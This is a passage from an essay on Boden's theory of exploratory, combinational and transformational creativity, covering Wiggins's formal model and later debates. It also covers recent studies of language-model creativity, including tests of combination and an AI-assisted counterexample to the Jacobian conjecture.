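Wiggins writes the conceptual space as C = ⟦R⟧(U). The double brackets denote a function that uses the rules R to give every concept in the universe U a score between 0 and 1, and concepts that score 0.5 or more belong to the space. People who work in the same style largely agree on R, but T, the method of searching the space, belongs to the individual. An expert organist and a struggling student may both know the rules of harmony in Bach's chorales, but only the organist can harmonise a melody convincingly at sight.

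The definition of R also helps answer Dartnall's objection. R only has to test whether an object belongs to the space, not construct the object. A sculpture could pass the test however the sculptor made it, and T could describe chiselling as well as assembly.

A very small universe can show how the parts interact. Let U be the eight three-letter strings of *a* and *b*, and let R ban adjacent *b*'s, which leaves five strings in the space. Two creators start from *aaa*. One uses a narrow search, in which only the first or last letter may change, and the other uses a wide search, in which any letter may change.

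| String | Allowed by R | Narrow search reaches it | Wide search reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| aab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| baa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| bab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| aba | Yes | No | Yes |
| abb | No | No | Yes |
| bba | No | No | Yes |
| bbb | No | No | Yes |

The narrow search can never change the middle letter, so it misses *aba*, even though the rules of the style allow it. Boden's account does not cover such a case, because it does not distinguish what a style permits from what a particular person can reach. Wiggins treats a change of technique as a separate kind of transformation that leaves the conceptual space unchanged.

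The wide search finds *aba*, but it also produces three strings that R excludes. Wiggins calls this *aberration*, and chose the negative word because changes to accepted styles often meet with hostility in the art world. How R and T should change depends on E. If E values only strings that read the same in both directions, then *bbb* is valuable and *abb* and *bba* are not, so R should expand to include *bbb* and T should change to avoid the other two. If E valued none of the three, only T would need to change.

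E also helps distinguish two ways of getting stuck. If E assigns value only to *aba*, the creator with the narrow search misses it even though it is in the space, and a better search technique solves the problem. If E assigns value only to *bbb*, no search within the rules can succeed, so the creator has to break or change the rules, or judge by other standards.

Dropping the ban on adjacent *b*'s transforms the space, enlarging it from five strings to eight, but the creator with the narrow search still produces the same four strings. Changing the search technique instead would have brought *aba* within reach under the old rules.

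### Exploration on another level

Wiggins concludes from the model that Boden was wrong to treat transformation as inherently superior to exploration. In a large space, a valuable idea may be so hard to reach that finding it is a greater achievement than changing a rule. A transformation may add only a single item to the space, as it would if R kept its ban on adjacent *b*'s but made an exception for *abb*. Wiggins also concludes that an outsider often cannot tell which kind of change has taken place. He classes Kekulé's ring as a change to R, but if chemists had drawn open strings only out of habit, it was a change to T.

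The other conclusion is that transformation is exploration at the meta-level, as Bundy had conjectured informally. Since people can write rules down in a language, sets of rules can form a universe to search. In the small example, this universe might contain the rules "no adjacent *b*'s", "no adjacent *a*'s" and "no ban at all". Moving from one rule to another explores this universe and transforms the space of strings. Wiggins's minimum test for such a step is whether the new rules and technique together yield some new concept that is valuable under E. If only *bbb* is valuable under E, dropping the ban on adjacent *b*'s is enough for the creator with the wide search, who already reaches that string. The creator with the narrow search must also change technique.

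Wiggins still thinks that transformation is special in one respect. He argues that to search through sets of rules, a creator must in some sense be aware of the rules. Someone who breaks one by a happy accident shows "serendipitous" creativity. Boden requires much less, only that the old rules could not have produced the idea. To meet Wiggins's requirement, her account of Schoenberg would need evidence that he was aware of the rules, such as letters or sketches, which she does not provide.

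The model includes E, but Wiggins deliberately leaves aside how anyone should judge a concept's value, although Boden, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, expected evaluation to be harder to automate in AI than the generation of ideas. In 2012 Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, corrected some formal slips in the model and spelled out how a meta-level search defines a complete system on the level below, with its own norms, values and search method. He had earlier been more sceptical about the underlying theory, concluding in *The transformational creativity hypothesis* (2006) that the terms "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support falsifiable claims, though he did not think this need stop people from writing creative programs.

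### Boden's answer

Boden replied to Wiggins in a brief parenthesis in 2009. She noted the view that transformation is exploration on a meta-level, "so that there's no real distinction here". She answered that exploration changes none of a space's initial rules, while transformation changes some of them. Her example was the genetic algorithm, whose "metarules" change other rules but stay the same.

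This does not refute Wiggins, who had argued that the distinction is valid but lies between levels. Her example fits his model. A genetic algorithm with fixed metarules explores a space of programs, and what it finds there may transform a space of images, so whether the process counts as exploration or transformation depends on the level being described.

Later in the same article, Boden concedes that there is "no clear-cut distinction between exploratory and transformational creativity", because any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. Even the average Sunday painter slightly changes the style they learned, so she thinks it is probably best to count superficial "tweaking" as exploration. People then have to judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

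The concession undermines her answer to Wiggins. If tweaking is exploration, then exploration also changes some rules, and it must differ from transformation in how deep the changed rules lie. Boden's order of decisions for the Prairie Houses measures this depth for one style, but neither she nor Wiggins offers a general measure.

### Counting what depends on a rule

*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) combines Boden's theory with the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, in a model that offers a measure for scientific theories. Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within an accepted framework, until results that do not fit cause a crisis and a revolution replaces the framework. In Boden's terms, the puzzle-solving is mostly exploration or combination, and the revolution is a transformation.

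Schapiro and colleagues represent a scientific conceptual space as a network of constraints, each of which is a set of permitted items. An arrow runs from constraint A to constraint B if B permits everything that A permits, which means that A depends on B. The arrows never form a loop. Constraints that depend on no others are *axioms*, and the rest are *rules*. The "transformative potential" of a constraint is the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or through a chain of arrows.

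Their main result is that the constraint with the greatest potential must be an axiom, provided that the space contains at least one rule. The proof starts with the rule that has the most dependents. Because this rule is not an axiom, it depends on some other constraint. Everything that depends on the rule also depends on that constraint, and so does the rule itself, so the constraint has more dependents than the rule. No other rule has more dependents than this one, so the constraint must be an axiom.

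Schapiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with the move to sun-centred astronomy, non-Euclidean geometry and relativity. Newtonian physics treats time as absolute and defines momentum as mass times velocity, *p = mv*. Once physicists assumed that the speed of light, *c*, is constant, they had to replace this formula with *p = mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The two formulas almost agree at everyday speeds, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light the newer one gives a momentum 25 per cent larger. The model is meant to explain why such a discovery had wide effects, not to reconstruct how the scientists made it.

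The theorem does not show that changing any axiom matters more than changing any rule, since an axiom with no dependents has a potential of zero. The result also follows closely from the definitions, because the model measures depth by counting dependents and defines axioms as the constraints at the end of every chain of dependence. The count gives only the number of constraints that a change *could* affect.

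A more serious problem is that the count depends on how the rules are worded. For example, the space of strings might have a further rule that permits only *aaa*, *aab* and *aba*. All three already obey the ban on adjacent *b*'s, so this rule depends on the ban, and the ban has a potential of one. If the further rule were instead "the string must start with *a*", it would also permit *abb* on its own, so it would no longer depend on the ban, and the ban's potential would fall to zero. Yet in both versions, the two rules together permit the same three strings.

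Boden's measure of depth for the Prairie Houses has the same weakness, because it depends on which grammar someone chooses. The graph model improves on her appeal to judgment where specialists already agree on the axioms and what follows from them. Schapiro and colleagues expect it to suit mathematics, engineering theory and computer science best. For a style of music or painting, someone would first have to decide which rules are the axioms, so the measure would still depend on the judgment it was supposed to replace.

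## Studies of people and of present AI systems

Boden offered her theory as an account of human thinking, and psychologists joined the debate early. Two of the 1994 commentaries in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* discussed the thinker's own experience: *Respecting the phenomenology of human creativity*, where "phenomenology" means what an experience is like, and *Conscious thought processes and creativity*, by the psychologist Maria Ippolito. A theory of rules can describe which rule Kekulé changed, for example, but it leaves out most of the experience, including what he noticed just before he changed it.

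### Personal insight and eminence

Psychologists also grade creativity by achievement. In 2009 James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto proposed a scale with four levels. "Mini-c" is a personal insight, such as a pupil's own way of making sense of a lesson. "Little-c" is everyday creativity that other people can recognise, "Pro-c" is the work of experts, and "Big-C" is the work of people remembered as great.

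This scale ranks achievements, while Boden's terms describe whether an idea is new to one person or new in history, so her two terms do not match the scale's two ends. P-creativity resembles mini-c in that the idea need only be new to one person, but Big-C ideas are P-creative too. H-creativity does not require eminence, since a pun by JAPE may be new in history and still be a minor joke.

Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that transformational creativity happens all the time in ordinary life, though people often assume it is the highest form of creativity. A coach who tells a beginner to hold a golf club as if it were a bird changes how the beginner thinks about the grip, even if every other golfer already knows the trick.

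Boden wrote in 2009 that experimental psychologists who specialise in creativity "almost always" study combination. Combination suits laboratory experiments because an experimenter can give anyone two words and ask for a link between them. Studying exploration or transformation requires people who already know a style well. If Boden was right, experiments have mostly examined the type of creativity that depends least on conceptual spaces, the most distinctive part of her theory.

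### Unlikely or impossible

Luke and Cronin found a similar imbalance in AI research. They searched the 755 papers from the 2010–2025 meetings of the International Conference on Computational Creativity, the field's main conference. The word "transformational" appeared in 79 of them, and only 37 discussed transformational creativity more than in passing. The proportion in recent years was half that of earlier years. Luke and Cronin think the field has had little influence on AI because it concentrates on exploration, which they regard as ordinary search and optimisation.

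They also drop the idea that a conceptual space has a boundary. In their model, a way of looking at a problem gives each possible idea some chance of coming to mind, and transformation changes those chances. A benzene ring was therefore never invalid for Kekulé, "just too unusual a solution for him to likely see".

This fits the history better than Boden's version, because Couper and Loschmidt had already proposed ring structures. But it gives up her original distinction between ideas that could not have occurred before and ideas that could have but did not. If the ring was only unlikely, then transformation and combination both produce improbable ideas. They still differ in that a transformation makes a whole family of related ideas more likely at once, as Kekulé's ring did for the rest of aromatic chemistry.

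Luke and Cronin acknowledge that transformation might be of little use to AI. People may need it mainly because they have biases and a limited working memory, and computers are much less limited in these ways.

### Combination in people and language models

Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three types for computers. A program can join stored ideas endlessly, but it has trouble picking out the ones worth having. Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter works because the knitter is mending a torn sleeve, as sleep mends a worried mind. Readers understand it because they know that knitting can repair clothes as well as make them. Boden thought combination was the easiest type for people, who have a lifetime's stock of such knowledge and form associations without having to learn how. No AI system had anything comparable in 2009.

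Boden judged that computers had done much better at exploration. The painter Harold Cohen wrote AARON, a program that made coloured drawings, and called himself a first-class colourist but AARON a world-class one. Hofstadter had believed that traditional AI methods could never compose music of human quality, but he changed his mind after playing new "Chopin mazurkas" by Emmy, the composer David Cope's program.

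Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so Boden's reason for the ranking needs a fresh test. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, provide one. The 2026 version of their paper covers 35 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They paired well-known things at random and set three tasks:

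- **Association:** Connect the two things by a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way by way of the song "Vincent", the painter Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy:** Find parallel facts about the two things and use them to invent something. A blue whale's skin hosts barnacles and a mattress cover hosts dust mites, so one model turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales.
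- **Blending:** Find an abstract description that fits both things, then invent something with features of each. One model combined Adam Smith and bacteria into a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals.

For comparison, Schapiro and colleagues recruited 120 adults online and kept 75 after screening for AI use. Each person did five items of each kind. AI judges marked the answers of both groups, and a skipped item scored zero.

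| Task | Valid answers, models | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The people scored below nearly every model on each task. The results undercut Boden's reason for the ranking. She thought that association came naturally to people and that computers lacked the knowledge for it, yet the models scored highest on association and had their biggest lead over people there. Part of that lead may reflect how many facts the models know, since one false statement spoils a chain. Schapiro and colleagues also point out that their participants do not represent artists or scientists, who might do better. The use of AI judges is another weakness, because even when all three judges of the analogies and blends agreed with each other, they matched human judgment only 75 per cent of the time.

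The tasks capture much of what Boden meant by combination. She counted analogy as one form, and she required an intelligible path between the two ideas, which a valid answer supplies. But Schapiro and colleagues chose both ideas in advance, whereas Shakespeare had to think of knitting himself. They also count an answer as useful if its statements are true or its description fits, so a dull connection can count as useful. Separate scores measure surprise, by how far apart the meanings are, and originality, by how much an answer differs from others. None of these scores shows whether a reader would find the result interesting, and Boden thought producing interesting combinations was the hard part.

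Blending was the hardest task for both groups. When the models failed, it was usually at the abstract description. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which describes only the bread. Once a model had a valid description, it produced a coherent invention 97.1 per cent of the time.

The models also tended to repeat one another. They produced 2,070 concepts, and about a fifth shared at least two features with another model's answer to the same item. The share was 37.3 per cent for blends and 2.6 per cent for analogies. Schapiro and colleagues place their test between P- and H-creativity. They chose pairs with no established connection, but they could not check whether anyone had ever thought of a connection between them.

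### Boden's types as instructions

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turned each of Boden's three types of creativity into a procedure for a language model. In the combinational procedure, the model looks for a similar problem in a distant field, identifies the mechanism that solves it, and applies that mechanism to the original problem. In the exploratory procedure, it starts from an existing solution and tries variations under the same rules, keeping the best for the next round. In the transformational procedure, it lists the assumptions behind the problem, changes some of them, and looks for solutions under the new rules. It discards any change that alters the goal or removes the difficulty.

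They tried the procedures on three design problems: managing traffic on a one-lane bridge, setting an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand, and bringing separate social groups together. GPT-4o produced ten solutions to each problem with each procedure, and ten more with each of four ordinary prompting methods. Ten doctoral students rated the solutions, but no people attempted the problems. The creativity score is the average of novelty and usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

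| Method | Bridge | Tariff | Social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational procedure | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Exploratory procedure | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Transformational procedure | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Best ordinary method with GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, single prompt | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The transformational procedure came first on two problems, but its margins were small given that there were only ten solutions. On the third, two other models did better with a single prompt than GPT-4o did with any procedure. In a second experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, had to propose scientific hypotheses for 100 tasks. An AI judge compared the results in pairs, with many ties. The exploratory procedure won 32.7 per cent of its comparisons, the combinational one 19.5 per cent and the transformational one 17.3 per cent.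 When Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani switched to another small model, GLM-4-9B, a single plain prompt came first.

The combinational and exploratory procedures stay close to Boden's definitions, but the transformational one shares little with hers beyond the name. Boden counts an idea as transformational only if the old rules could not have produced it. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o could have reached the same bridge policy without changing an assumption. An assumption that a language model lists on request may also be only a habit of search, which in Wiggins's model belongs to the creator's technique and not to the conceptual space.

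Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tested whether the rule change affected quality by removing that step and leaving the rest of the procedure in place. On the hypothesis tasks, an AI judge preferred the full version in 54.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. When they removed the borrowing of mechanisms from the combinational procedure, the figure was 58.3 per cent.

These scores cannot show whether Boden's ranking is right, because the procedures differ in many ways besides the type of creativity. In the combinational procedure, the model often found a useful analogy and then lost it while writing the final hypothesis, which is a different weakness from the one Boden described.

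### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers a stricter test than ratings because mathematicians can check a proof and usually know whether a result is new. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. About 30 experts refereed the answers. At least one system passed review on seven of the problems.

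A person had already proved each theorem, so the theorems were not H-creative, but a new proof of one can be. For a problem about differential equations, one system found a correct proof that took a new route, different from the mathematicians' own, and the referees admired it. By contrast, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem.

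The Jacobian conjecture is a clearer case, because nobody had settled it. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, points very close together never land on the same point. The conjecture was that no two points then land on the same point, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo the first.

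In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for lists of three numbers, which also disproves the conjecture for longer lists. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) reports that Alpöge used the company's language model Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof. It also notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

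The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three new numbers:

1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that no two points map to the same point. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero.

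The mathematician Terence Tao explained the result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map is extremely quick to check, but Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

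Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be paired with the product of the other two, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why three points can map to the same point. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change cannot make the factors swap roles, so nearby pairs still give different cubics. The last step restricts the pairs to those described by three free coordinates. Tao could verify this step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

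The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was H-creative, but it looks exploratory. It follows all the existing rules for polynomials and was already there to be found, like the village on Boden's road map. It overturned a belief about what the space contains, but nobody had to give up a rule, because mathematicians knew the conjecture was unproved. Chemists before Kekulé, by contrast, may have treated open strings as a rule. The golf pupil is the opposite case, because one person's way of thinking changed but no idea was new in history.

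### Can a language model change the rules?

Three months before the counterexample, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models can combine and explore but do not reach transformation. They take transformation to mean dropping or altering a dimension that defines the field, for example by deriving a novel non-Euclidean geometry or starting an unprecedented artistic style. The agents plan, use tools and act on the results, but at each step the model predicts a likely continuation from what it has learned of human language. Their tools reflect how people already understand a field, and any new tool an agent makes comes from the same kind of prediction.

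The Jacobian result was exploratory, so it does not contradict their conclusion, but it does weaken one of their reasons. They say that models of human language remain subject to human limits, yet Fable helped to find something that human mathematicians had missed. They also make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. They note that developers commonly reward models for correct answers after the initial training, so the exception could cover many current systems.

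Their argument also confuses how a model chooses words with what those words describe. A model can use one fixed method to choose words that describe a changed set of rules, much as a genetic algorithm can change its rules using fixed metarules, so predicting text does not rule out transformation. It remains an open question whether models make *valuable* changes to rules when nobody tells them to. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that no test can settle this, because whoever designed the test would first have to work out the new dimension, which is the creative step. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks.

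Fanelli (2026), in *The Next Fourier Transform*, suggests distinguishing a conceptual revolution from the solution of a problem by what happens to mathematics afterwards. Solving a problem changes that problem's status, while a conceptual revolution changes how problems relate to one another. Fanelli's main example is a plucked guitar string. Eighteenth-century mathematicians described its motion both as travelling waves and as a sum of smooth vibrations, but had no settled language for how smooth curves could add up to the sharp corner where a finger pulls the string. Fourier analysis later connected the two descriptions, and the same methods worked for heat flow.

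Fanelli treats the difficulty of carrying a method from problem P to problem Q as a cost, *c*(P → Q). An innovation changes this cost by

Δ(P, Q) = *c*_new(P → Q) − *c*_old(P → Q).

If the cost fell from 5 to 1, for instance, the change would be −4. A revolution requires large, lasting changes across many problems in a group chosen beforehand. Since these costs have no natural scale, someone still has to judge what counts as a large change.

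Fanelli lists four signs to look for in AI. The system recognises that several problems are hard because of how people represent them. It finds a substantially different representation without a hint about which to use. The new representation makes it easier to carry methods between several problems, and other people can reuse it.

By Fanelli's standard, the Jacobian counterexample clearly changed the status of a problem. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two. The later explanation, which treats the map as a multiplication of polynomials, could change more if mathematicians use it elsewhere, but after a few months it is too early to tell. Fanelli's standard is stricter than Boden's. For Boden, someone who replaces an axiom and obtains one valuable new theory has transformed a conceptual space, even if the change never helps with any other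 problem.

Fanelli proposes giving an AI system new groups of problems that become much easier once the solver abandons the obvious way of representing them, without telling the system that it needs to do this. Asking the system to rediscover Fourier analysis would be a weaker test, because a model trained on modern mathematics may already have learned the answer.
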